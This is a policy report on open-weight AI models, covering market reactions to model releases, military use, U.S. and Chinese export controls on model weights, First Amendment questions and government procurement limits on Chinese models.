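By the end of the window, yields on 30-year bonds had fallen by 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points around closed releases and risen by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open ones. The effect was close to zero when all 47 releases were pooled. The difference between open and closed releases held up in most checks, but in some the rise around open releases was not clearly distinguishable from the normal trend.

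The yields did not respond differently to Chinese and non-Chinese open models, or to models closer to the frontier, so bond investors don't seem to have been reacting to a change in the race between the United States and China. Open models may push yields up by leading many more firms to borrow and invest in AI. But a window of about six weeks contains a lot of other news, and the result can be causal only if release dates are unrelated to everything else that moves yields. Björkegren's results for share prices were too noisy to support a conclusion.

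Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, compared how share prices moved around the releases of DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3. Markets reacted to R1 a week after its release, so he measured the change from the close on Friday, January 24, 2025, to the close on Monday, January 27. For K3, he measured from the close on July 15, 2026, the day before its service opened, to the close on July 17, the day after.

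| | DeepSeek-R1 | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 | −1.5% | −1.5% |
| Nasdaq 100 | −3.0% | −3.1% |
| Nvidia | −17.0% | −4.6% |
| Alphabet | −4.2% | −6.5% |
| Alibaba | +2.9% | −0.7% |
| MiniMax | Not listed | −17.1% |
| Zhipu AI (Z.ai) | Not listed | −35.1% |

The overall declines were almost identical, but different companies bore the losses. Taboga argues that R1's low reported training cost made investors doubt that AI would need so many chips, which hurt Nvidia. Moonshot did not claim a low training cost for K3, and it charged prices closer to those of the leading closed models. K3 therefore mainly competed with companies that sold similar models and little else, such as Z.ai and MiniMax.

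Taboga does not present these figures as the effect of the releases. Companies were reporting earnings in both periods, and in July 2026 investors were also revaluing chip companies and reacting to renewed fighting between the United States and Iran. The K3 window also closed ten days before Moonshot published the weights, so it can show only how investors reacted to the new service and the promise of open weights.

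Investors can also be wrong. Nvidia lost 17 percent of its value when they expected AI to need fewer chips. But cheaper models led people to use far more AI, and Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $44 billion in the spring of 2025 to $82 billion a year later.

Even an accurate share price would be a poor measure of a technical lead, because it reflects expected profits. An American company could stay ahead for years and still lose value if cheap open models forced it to cut prices. Or it could lose its lead and stay profitable, because customers also pay for tools, support, security guarantees and reliable service. Moonshot, for example, had to stop accepting new subscribers within days of K3's release because it lacked the capacity to serve them.

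The two companies with the most to lose from open models, OpenAI and Anthropic, were not listed on a stock exchange in July. Taboga could use only futures traded on cryptocurrency exchanges. The OpenAI futures fell 5 percent and the Anthropic futures fell 1.8 percent. Few people trade these contracts, so their prices are weak evidence of what investors in general believed.

### Military use

The developer of a closed model can refuse to let an army use it, even the army of the developer's own country. Anthropic did not allow the U.S. military to use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

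Meta's license for Llama also ruled out military use, but Chinese military researchers used it anyway. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper by six Chinese researchers, including some from the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. They had trained an early Llama model with 13 billion weights on about 100,000 records of military dialogue. The result, ChatBIT, was meant to help gather intelligence and support decisions. The researchers did not say whether the military had put it into service. Meta dismissed the Llama model as outdated.

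Procurement records are better evidence of what the Chinese military wants to buy. In October 2025, Reuters found that Chinese military bodies had named DeepSeek's models in about a dozen tenders that year and Alibaba's Qwen in one. A U.S. official had earlier claimed that DeepSeek appeared more than 150 times in the procurement records of China's military and defense industry, but Reuters could not verify the number. A tender doesn't prove that a supplier delivered a working system.

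There is less evidence of systems in the field. In February 2025 the state-owned arms maker Norinco unveiled a self-driving military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek, but the unveiling doesn't show that troops have received it. The clearest case of actual use is medical. The South China Morning Post reported in March 2025 that a Chinese military hospital had authorized a 70-billion-weight version of R1 to suggest treatments, with all data staying on the hospital's own servers. DeepSeek had made that version by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, so the hospital's model was partly American.

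The U.S. military can benefit from open weights in the same way. Days after the report on ChatBIT, Meta allowed American defense agencies and contractors to use Llama, and the contractor Scale AI introduced a version called Defense Llama.

Stopping American companies from publishing weights would now do little to hold back the Chinese military. Its tenders mostly name a Chinese developer, and if DeepSeek stopped publishing its models, the military could still get them directly from the company.

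## What U.S. law can reach once a model or method is published

U.S. export law applies mainly to technology and software that the public cannot already get. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which BIS writes and enforces, can cover the unpublished weights of Claude Fable 5.2 but not the published weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro or Amazon's Ergo. BIS or Congress could change this for future American releases, but neither can do much about a file that people around the world have already downloaded.

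### The published exclusion

Under section 734.7 of the EAR, unclassified technology or software counts as published once the public can get it and is free to pass it on. Posting it on an open website or presenting it at a conference that anyone can attend is enough. Published items are not subject to the EAR. Unpublished items are, but exporters need a license only for certain items, destinations, recipients and uses.

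The Export Administration Regulations don't cover a paper on a training method once it is public, or drafts that researchers send to foreign reviewers. The regulations still cover any details the researchers leave out. But the Bureau of Industry and Security has no control category for methods of training language models, so an American engineer can usually explain an unpublished method to a Chinese colleague without a license. The main exceptions are colleagues who work for a blacklisted company or on a restricted use, such as military intelligence.

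Published code is exempt too, with two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays subject to the EAR, and so do files posted online that a machine can use directly to make a gun. BIS wrote both exceptions into the exclusion, so it can narrow the exclusion when it considers a published file dangerous enough.

Weights qualify for the exclusion when anyone can download them. A license that requires products to display the model's name, as Kimi K2's did, probably doesn't change that, but one that barred users from sharing the file might. The exclusion helps even blacklisted companies. After BIS put Zhipu, now known as Z.ai, on its Entity List in January 2025, American companies needed an export license to send it even an unpublished training script, but Z.ai can still download Ergo like anyone else.

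Closed weights stay subject to the EAR, because selling a model's answers does not publish the file that produces them.

### Stopping a release and recalling one

Before an American developer publishes a model's weights, the file has not spread and the government knows which company to regulate. BIS could remove large models from the exclusion for published material, as it did with gun files, and require a license to release them. It could also send an order to a single company, though nobody has tested whether that would override the exclusion.

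After a model is released, a U.S. order can bind only people and companies within reach of U.S. law, such as the developer, American cloud companies and the download site Hugging Face. If a Chinese company publishes the model, U.S. export law cannot stop the first release or recall it. The U.S. government can still limit the use of Chinese models inside the United States, but only under other laws.

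An August article in Tech Policy Press argued that mandatory safety reviews would be ineffective unless the government also banned the models that failed them, including open ones. It likened the objection that only law-abiding Americans would obey such a ban to a familiar argument against gun control. The comparison has some merit, since a ban can reduce harm without stopping everyone. But one remaining copy of a model can supply any number of users, without the manufacturing and delivery that each gun requires.

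### The 2025 control on model weights

The U.S. government's most detailed attempt to control model weights was part of the Biden administration's last major chip rule. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), created a control category, 4E091, for the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, and required a license to send them to any country. Companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries and territories could use an exception if they stored the weights securely. BIS would by default refuse most other applicants. The rule did not restrict customers' access to a model through an app or an API.

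BIS chose training compute as a stand-in for capability and said it would consider better measures as they became available. Compute proved a poor stand-in for later models. Grok 4 would probably have been above the limit, while the higher-scoring GPT-5 and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would probably have been below it. The rule sometimes also counted compute used to train other models, which could have put some of these above the limit.

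The rule exempted open weights. BIS gave three reasons: it knew of no open model above the limit, the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones, and the benefits of open release outweighed the risks "for now". As examples of who benefits, it mentioned small research groups studying safety and small companies building translation software.

*The Open-Weight Paradox* is about an odd result of this exemption. An American developer would have needed a license to send a closed model's weights to a single customer in India, and BIS would probably have refused it. But the developer could have posted the same weights for anyone in the world to download, including people in India and China, without a license.

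### How the threshold moved

BIS did not want to control closed models that offered nothing beyond what was already free. A note to 4E091 therefore tied the limit to the best open model. The limit was the larger of two numbers:

T = max(10²⁶, N)

N is the number of operations that the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open-weight model on widely used benchmarks. The open model's developer may have used a different number. The note also provided that N should not fall when algorithms improve, so that an exempt model would not become controlled again.

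Suppose an open model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations appears, and no published method could have produced an equally good model with fewer. The next table tracks the limit from that point.

| Event | N | Limit | Closed model trained on 1.5 × 10²⁶ | Closed model trained on 3 × 10²⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the open model appears | 5 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Controlled | Controlled |
| The open model appears | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled |
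| A new paper halves the compute needed to match it | 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Controlled |
| A better open model appears that takes 4 × 10²⁶ to match | 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | Exempt | Exempt |

If the first open model had been trained wastefully, and published methods could have matched it with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, the limit would have stayed at 10²⁶ and neither closed model would have become exempt.

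In its introduction to the rule, BIS described the exemption as covering closed models "less powerful" than the best open one. Under the note itself, the exemption depended on the number of training operations, which can lead to the opposite result. Anyone could have downloaded Kimi K2.5, which is about as good as Grok 4, but Grok 4's weights would have stayed under control because efficient open models never raise N above 10²⁶. The note would also have exempted a closed model far better than any open one if its developer had used secret methods to train it with fewer operations than the limit.

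The floating limit was thus designed for open models that catch up by using as much compute as closed ones, but open models have mostly caught up by using less.

### Derived, distilled and foreign-made models

Companies often train an open model further and keep the result private. Under 4E091, such a model stayed exempt unless the extra training exceeded the higher of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations and 25 percent of N. The introduction to the rule gave the first figure as 2 × 10²⁵, which looks like a mistake, since 2.5 × 10²⁵ is a quarter of 10²⁶.

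Suppose an open model was trained on 9 × 10²⁵ operations and N is the same. A company that added 2 × 10²⁵ operations would bring the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶, above the basic limit, but its model would be exempt. If it added 3 × 10²⁵ instead, the model would need a license unless the company published it.

Another note dealt with distillation. If more than 10 percent of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model (the teacher), the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the teacher's weights were closed, the developer also had to count the teacher's training. Suppose a student model took 4 × 10²⁵ operations to train, 15 percent of them on answers from a closed teacher that had taken 8 × 10²⁵. The total would be at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, so the rule would cover the student even though its own training was well below the limit. With an open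 teacher, the total would be little more than 4 × 10²⁵. The note would not have stopped Chinese developers from copying Claude and publishing the result, because the rule exempted published weights regardless of how they were made.

The rule also covered closed weights made abroad, through a foreign direct product rule, which extends U.S. jurisdiction to foreign goods made with certain American technology or equipment. A company in the United Arab Emirates that used Nvidia chips to train a closed model above the limit would have needed a U.S. license to send the weights to a customer in Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security reasoned that nobody could train at that scale without advanced chips, and that many foreign developers used chips made with U.S. technology. The company could still have avoided the requirement by publishing the weights.

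### What became of the rule

On May 13, 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not repeal it. A year later, GAO, Congress's auditor, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect and that the decision not to enforce it was itself a rule that Congress had a right to review. The Bureau of Industry and Security rescinded the rule on November 19, 2026, in the same document that restricted remote access to chips.

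That removed the only control category written for model weights. Closed weights remain subject to the EAR, so a company still needs a license to send them to an embargoed country or a blacklisted company, or for certain military uses. The government can also require a particular company to get a license for a particular item by sending it what BIS calls an "is informed" letter. The June 2026 order that led Anthropic to disable Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 was such a letter. It applied only to foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time.

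Both models stayed off for 18 days, according to R Street Institute's *Model Panic*. The law firm Steptoe reported that Fable came back with a new safety filter, which the department's AI lab had tested. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the administration's wider framework for new models as de facto licensing. The administration had not published that framework by mid-October, so outsiders did not know which models it covered.

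### Is using a hosted model an export?

The June letter concerned access to a running model, not the transfer of a file, and its legal basis is doubtful, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's country, but BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release. A customer who sends Fable a question receives an answer and never sees the weights, the design or the code.

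The department could reply that access to a model amounts to a release because customers can copy its abilities by training another model on its answers, a process called distillation. The essay responds that BIS does not treat giving someone object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though an expert can laboriously reconstruct source code from it. Distillation is also laborious, and it produces a different model with some of the same skills.

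The government can also argue more broadly that export controls have always reached intangible technology and software, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern (Loveless, *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*). This argument better supports controlling the weights than controlling each conversation. If a court rejected the letter's theory, Congress could still write a clearer law for hosted models.

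Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on June 23. Among other things, it argued that Fable and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from the president's sanctions powers. But that limit is in the sanctions statute, and the EAR now rest on a different law, the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Harvard Law Review also considers the EAR's exclusion for published material a plausible defense for Anthropic. That defense looks weak for a closed model, because Anthropic made a service widely available but not the software behind it.

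### What publication did to encryption controls

The United States has tried before to keep widely useful software from spreading abroad. Until the end of 1996, the State Department treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export mass-market software only with weak keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) possible values, few enough for a well-equipped attacker to try them all. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work, so searching for a 128-bit key takes 2⁸⁸ times as long, but using one requires almost no extra computation from its owner.

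Publication undermined these controls in two ways. First, in 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon appeared abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years and closed the case in early 1996 without charges. Second, publishers used the legal protection for books, since the government allowed a book of source code to leave the country but not a disk with the same text. MIT Press printed PGP's source code in 1995, and in 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a later version and rebuilt the program from it.

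President Clinton transferred most encryption controls to BIS in late 1996. The EAR gave encryption software special treatment because of its "functional capacity" rather than any informational value, and that rationale was still in the rules when BIS wrote 4E091. In January 2000 BIS largely relented and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government. Publication was not the only cause of this change, since foreign competitors, lobbying by American software companies and lawsuits had also weakened the controls by then.

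The comparison between PGP and AI fits small open models best. Anyone can run one on an ordinary computer, and an export ban would do about as little to stop their spread as it did to stop PGP's.

The comparison with encryption fits published methods badly. Publishing an encryption method more or less published the product too, because a competent programmer could read the paper and write a working program within days. A reader of Moonshot's papers would still need the compute to train a model.

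The largest open models fall in between. Moonshot has already trained K3.1 Pro, but running it still takes data-center chips. Models this large also could not practically be exported as printed books, as encryption code was in the 1990s. At 3,000 bytes to a page, the 1.56 terabytes of Kimi K3 would fill about 520 million pages. The U.S. government can now withhold chips that developers need to train and serve large models, whereas in the 1990s it had no scarce hardware to withhold from people who wanted to encrypt their email.

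### From source code to model weights

The main court decisions on whether software is speech came from lawsuits in the 1990s. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, along with a paper explaining it. The State Department told him he needed a license, and he sued.

In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled two to one for Bernstein in May 1999. The majority held that cryptographers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a license on vague national security grounds, the process had no firm final deadline, and applicants could not get a court to review a refusal. The panel did not decide whether object code is speech.

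People often give the decision more authority than it has. The full court withdrew the opinion that September to rehear the case, BIS changed its rules before the rehearing, and a trial judge dismissed the case in 2003.

*Junger v. Daley* is the firmer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians can. But the court also held that the government may regulate what code does if it shows that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it "in a direct and material way". The court sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules met this test.

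In 2001 the Second Circuit applied similar reasoning in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*. It agreed that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order that barred a magazine from posting it, because the order targeted what the program did.

No comparable decision settles whether the First Amendment protects model weights. The argument for protection is that researchers publish weights to share results, and other researchers study them to learn how models work. It doesn't matter under *Junger* that ordinary people can't read them, because the court did not require that. The argument against protection is that nobody wrote the numbers to express anything. An algorithm produced them, and even experts can interpret only a small part of what they do, which makes them closer to object code than to source code. Another argument against protection is that people download weights mostly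 to run them.

Courts would probably protect papers on training methods much more strongly. They have seldom let the government stop publication, even on national security grounds. In 1979 the government won a temporary order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after a newspaper printed similar information.

### How a licensing scheme might survive

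Vagle (2026) finds it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing regime should include First Amendment protections anyway. This is a sensible precaution, because if the government omits them and a court later decides that weights are speech, the court could strike down the whole scheme.

The Supreme Court described the necessary protections in *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 case about film censorship. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To stop a film, it must promptly go to court and prove that the law allows it to do so. In later cases, the Court required definite standards so that officials can't refuse whatever they dislike. It has been more lenient toward licensing rules that don't depend on what the speaker says.

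Such a scheme might cover only the weights of models that score above a stated level on named tests of ability in hacking or biological weapons. It would not cover papers or ordinary code. BIS would have perhaps 30 days to decide, and the developer could publish if BIS missed the deadline. Existing export law would be a poor basis for the scheme because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from the usual statute on judicial review of agencies, although companies can still bring constitutional claims.

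Open models available elsewhere also affect the legal argument, because the test in *Junger* requires the government to show that a control would actually reduce harm. That would be hard to show for Ergo, since anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is generally stronger. The government would have a much better case for controlling an American model with dangerous abilities that no open model had. A limit that rises with the best open model, like the one in 4E091, would therefore make a licensing scheme easier to defend in court, but only if the limit measured ability rather than operations.

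The same reasoning weakens the case for American licensing over time, because each strong Chinese release makes it harder to show that holding back an American model of similar ability prevents anything.

### What export controls can still reach

Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control once they publish weights. He argues that export controls can still work, but only at chokepoints that people cannot easily get around.

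Chips are the clearest candidate for what U.S. law can still reach after a model is published. The exclusion for published material covers only technology and software, so it doesn't exempt physical goods, even when their designs are widely known. Chip controls can therefore still hinder the development of K3.1 Pro's successor, even though nobody can recall K3.1 Pro itself.

U.S. law can also reach closed weights. BIS can control transfers of the file, and the owner usually has commercial reasons to guard it. This protects whatever lead the closed companies have, but only until an open model catches up or the owner publishes the weights.

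U.S. law may also reach technical help. The exclusion for published material covers a published model, but not necessarily the unpublished knowledge an engineer uses to show a foreign army how to adapt it. Encryption rules provide a precedent. Under a note in the EAR, Americans may need authorization to help foreigners build certain encryption products "even if the underlying encryption algorithm" is in the public domain. BIS could write a similar rule for models, which would cover consultants and cloud companies but not a foreign engineer who worked from public instructions.

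Controls could also apply to a model's answers. An article in Just Security argues that frontier models can probably generate technical information that is already under export control, such as data on weapons, whatever the government does about weights. But the existing rules were written for a known exporter sending a fixed document to a known recipient. A hosting company can at least filter answers, but when someone runs an open model at home in another country, no American exporter is involved.

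Critics doubt that even well-placed controls are worthwhile. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that the government should abandon export controls that fail to achieve their aims, and that the companies providing access to models are often in the best position to act against misuse. Those companies could act against misuse of the models they host, open or closed, but not against a capable attacker who runs the weights privately.

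The June shutdown is the critics' best example of a control that backfired. The R Street Institute argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers of cheaper open models and showed foreign customers that Washington could switch off an American product. Use of open models has grown since then, which is consistent with this argument, but the growth began well before June and price explains much of it.

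Another article in Just Security points out that extending controls to open weights would require developers to check the identity of everyone who downloaded a model, which would effectively end open access. The controls would also do little about misuse by Americans or by users of foreign models. These objections are strong against a general rule but weaker against one limited to the few models with exceptional abilities in hacking or biology.

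A July article in Lawfare raised a further objection, calling it a fallacy that denying models to rivals keeps the United States ahead. A more moderate article in Just Security in August accepted that controls on chipmaking equipment still impose meaningful costs and delays, and that export controls may buy time, but argued that they can no longer determine who leads in AI. Khawam's position is compatible with this argument, since a control at a good chokepoint can be useful without deciding who leads.

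## What the U.S. government has done about open models

The U.S. government has not stopped any developer from publishing a language model's weights, and as of mid-October 2026 it had not banned Chinese open models from the American market. The two leading models it shut off in 2026, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, were American and closed. These choices are imperfect evidence of what officials thought they could control, because officials also dropped some measures they considered possible but not worth the drawbacks.

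### From monitoring open models to promoting them

In October 2023, President Biden asked the Commerce Department how the government should treat models with public weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) answered in July 2024 with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. NTIA looked at marginal risk, meaning the danger that open weights add beyond that of closed models, search engines and other existing technology. It found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out for the future.

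NTIA therefore advised the government to collect evidence about open models, compare it with warning signs agreed in advance, and act if the risks grew. Possible actions included restricting the release of some models, but NTIA did not say what level of risk should trigger such restrictions.

Waiting for evidence makes sense only if the government can still act once it has the evidence. In July 2024 it probably could have acted, because the leading open developer was Meta, an American company that had released Llama 3.1 405B that month. Six months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, and restricting American developers could no longer keep the best open models off the internet.

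President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and his AI Action Plan of July 2025 shifted policy from monitoring open models to promoting them. The plan argued that open models let startups avoid depending on a closed provider and let companies avoid sending sensitive data to one. It also said open models had "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research. It left each developer to decide whether to publish its models' weights.

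The plan's steps were modest. It called for a better market in computing power, so that startups and universities could buy it without long contracts. It also called for giving researchers more computing resources. Under the plan, NTIA would help small businesses adopt open models, and CAISI would test Chinese models for security flaws and for alignment with Communist Party positions. The plan did not set aside money to train a leading American open model.

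### The Entity List additions that were held back

While the government promoted American open models, parts of it were preparing to act against Chinese developers. In 2025 an interagency committee approved adding DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and more than 100 other companies to the Entity List. Committee approval normally leads to a listing, but the administration held off to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, according to Reuters reporting relayed by Stan (2026) in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*. A State Department official had accused DeepSeek of supporting China's military and intelligence services.

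Diplomacy with China remained a reason for caution. In September, President Xi visited the White House, and the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

A listing would not affect weights that people have already downloaded. It requires American suppliers to get a license before they sell to the named company, but it does not stop Americans from using what the company publishes. Z.ai was already on the list when it released GLM-5.2, and American companies could still use the model.

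A listing could make DeepSeek's next model harder to train by cutting off American chips, software and technical help, but American suppliers would lose the sales. Lawfare points out that such measures restrict what goes into Chinese models but don't remove the incentives to build them. While Washington debated penalties, Chinese cities were competing to subsidize AI companies. Beijing, for example, offered vouchers for computing power.

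### Measures weighed after Kimi K3

Kimi K3's release in July 2026 revived several other ideas. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), citing Axios, lists security advisories, an executive order on liability, and rules based on supply-chain law. Officials worried about innovation had earlier blocked them all. According to Zhang's *Reported US push to ban Chinese AI models reflects anxiety* (2026), several of those officials, including the White House adviser Sriram Krishnan, had left by July, and national security hawks had become more vocal.

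The table includes the bills that followed in Congress.

| Measure | Latest reported status | Effect on downloaded weights | Who would bear the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity List additions | Committee approved them in 2025; administration held them back; no listing over distillation by mid-October 2026 | None | American suppliers and the listed developers |
| Security advisories about Chinese models | Under consideration in July 2026 | None, but some users might stop | Companies that switch models |
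| Liability for companies that host Chinese models | Blocked earlier; under discussion again in July 2026 | Hosts might drop the models; private copies would remain | Cloud companies and their customers |
| Supply-chain rules | Commerce drafted them in 2025; other officials blocked them | Could make business use illegal | American companies that use the models |
| Senate defense bill, section 1651 | Not law by mid-October 2026 | The Pentagon would have to stop using them | Defense contractors |
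| China FIREWALL Act | Introduced October 1, 2026; not law by mid-October | Federal agencies would have to remove them | Software companies that sell to the government |

The liability order would have required American hosting companies to guarantee the security of Chinese models and pay if someone compromised them. Suppose a host earns $2 million a year from a Chinese model and estimates a 1 percent chance each year of a $500 million claim. Its expected loss is $5 million a year, so it would drop the model or charge far more. Its largest customers could then run the model privately, so the order could have made it harder for the government to see how people use Chinese models.

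Supply-chain rules would have gone further. The Commerce Department can prohibit transactions in information technology from foreign adversaries, and in 2024 it used this power to ban sales of antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky. It did not punish people who kept using the software, but it cut off updates, and antivirus software soon becomes useless without them. A downloaded model works without updates, so a ban on Chinese models would need to prohibit use as well as sales, and the government would have to find out what companies run on their own servers. Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks whether anyone could implement a ban on open weights at all.

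Large companies would probably obey even a ban that was hard to enforce, because they have auditors and a lot to lose. The ban would be least effective against people with bad intentions. Anthropic's chief executive made this argument against a ban on business use, saying that "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses", as quoted in The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei doubles down on open-weight risk stance*.

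By July, officials favored discouraging Chinese models gradually, through procurement rules, the threat of listings and public warnings. One of Axios' sources called this approach "slower and more durable" than a ban. The pressure may lead companies to drop Chinese models before any rule exists, though companies that do no federal business have less reason to.

### Procurement limits

The government has the most power over its own purchases. The defense law for fiscal 2026 required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems. Section 1651 of the Senate's bill for fiscal 2027 would extend the prohibition to ten named companies, including Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai), according to Zhou.

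The section also covers derivative models, which are substantially based on a restricted model through further training, distillation, compression or merging. Without this provision, a contractor could retrain Kimi K3 slightly and sell it under a new name. But the definition could be hard to apply. An American developer might use Qwen to write a tenth of the training data for a new model, and an official would have to decide whether that made the model "substantially" derived from Qwen. The developer may be the only one with records of what it used.

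The China FIREWALL Act, from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Nick LaLota, would apply to the whole federal government. The White House budget office would have 60 days to write the rules. Agencies would have to remove the covered models from existing systems and stop buying software that relies on them, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research.

That bill could affect American products built on Chinese models. Harvey, for example, trained Kimi K3 further for legal work, and the bill would probably stop it from selling the resulting model to the Justice Department. Harvey could sell one version to law firms and another to the government, but it would have to pay to train and test both. A company that cannot afford two versions may drop the Chinese model for all its customers, so procurement rules can influence the private market without regulating it.

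Some lawmakers want to go beyond government purchases. Sharma (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Diplomacy* that seven senators urged the Commerce Department to scrutinize Chinese models and cited the program to remove Huawei equipment from American telephone networks. Congress has provided almost $5 billion for that program because small carriers could not afford to replace the hardware. Deleting a model is free, but companies would have to pay to adapt a replacement and check its answers, and would often pay more for each task. None of the proposals offers them compensation.

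### The attempt to compete with American open models

Two weeks after the AI Action Plan, OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 in 2019. The larger version has 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-center chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one runs on a good laptop. OpenAI paid for the training and allowed commercial use.

Before the release, OpenAI trained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what an attacker might achieve. The trained model did not reach the level that OpenAI's safety rules classed as high risk. This process was close to what NTIA had recommended, except that OpenAI tested its own model and made the decision itself.

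Reviewers praised gpt-oss for its speed and reasoning but found its general knowledge weak. It became the strongest American open model, somewhat behind the best from DeepSeek and Alibaba. OpenAI kept its best models closed, so among the company's own products, gpt-oss competed only with the cheaper ones.

The next serious American open models were backed by companies that make their money from other products. Reflection AI, a startup, released Beam in early October 2026, with 501 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active at a time. Nvidia had invested about $800 million in the startup and, by Zhou's account, was discussing investing more or hiring its core team. Nvidia gains when more companies run their own models, because those companies need chips. Amazon paid for Ergo, whose weights are free, and can earn money by renting out servers to run it. Meta has released Muse Glimmer, an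 open model small enough to run on a personal device.

Ergo had a good first week on OpenRouter, but there is little evidence yet of how widely companies will use it. It trails Kimi K3.1 Pro, though a company that sells to the Pentagon may accept a weaker model to avoid legal trouble. If section 1651 passes, Amazon would gain from a rule against its strongest open rivals.

The government has paid for very little open-model development. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation committed $75 million, and Nvidia $77 million, to an Allen Institute project to build fully open models for science. The money helps researchers but is well below the cost of a leading system. American open models near the frontier therefore depend on companies' commercial plans, as Chinese ones do. Meta led the field in 2024 but no longer does, and Amazon's plans could also change.

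Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* suggests a different way to help. It describes a cycle in which Western companies build the most advanced models, Chinese models gain some of their capabilities, and Western businesses then depend on the Chinese models. It proposes discussing a system that would give Western developers access to closed models, including who would qualify, how far their access should trail the frontier and what it should cost. American open developers could then learn legally from closed models, as Chinese developers allegedly do in secret. Closed companies would probably demand a high price or a long delay, because they would have to help their own competitors. Sequoia is an investment firm with stakes in AI companies that could benefit.

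### Whether Chinese developers will keep publishing

Open release has so far benefited both Chinese companies and the Chinese state. According to USCC, cheap open models attract users, and wide use helps developers improve the models. Stanford HAI reports that even Baidu, which had kept its models closed, began to publish the weights of some flagship models. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, add that open models give Chinese chipmakers models to design their chips for.

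The Chinese government also worries about losing control. In July 2026 its commerce ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the options went as far as barring public release. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports that the participants also discussed tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and that American models such as Claude Mythos had increased Beijing's concern.

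Nine days after the meeting became public, Xi encouraged open source in a speech in Shanghai. Some commentators took this as a final decision for openness. Webster (2026) disagrees in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, because the second of Xi's four points called for security and "controllability". Chinese policy has for years required both development and security, even when they conflict.

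On October 16, Beijing proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through apps, websites and APIs, or anything already public through open-source releases or papers. Companies would get simplified licenses for exporting open-source technology. Public comment closed on November 15 and the final rules are still to come, but exporters had to register certain transfers from the day of the announcement.

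The draft seems designed to apply just before a model's weights are published. A new open model with restricted technology would probably need a license before release, but the draft couldn't control K3.1 Pro's weights, which are already published. The Biden administration's 2025 rule did the opposite, restricting closed weights and exempting open ones.

China would forbid some exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) mentions the core technology of models trained on sensitive national data, and agents that serve national defense or critical infrastructure. Ordinary commercial models may fall outside these categories, depending on how officials interpret "sensitive".

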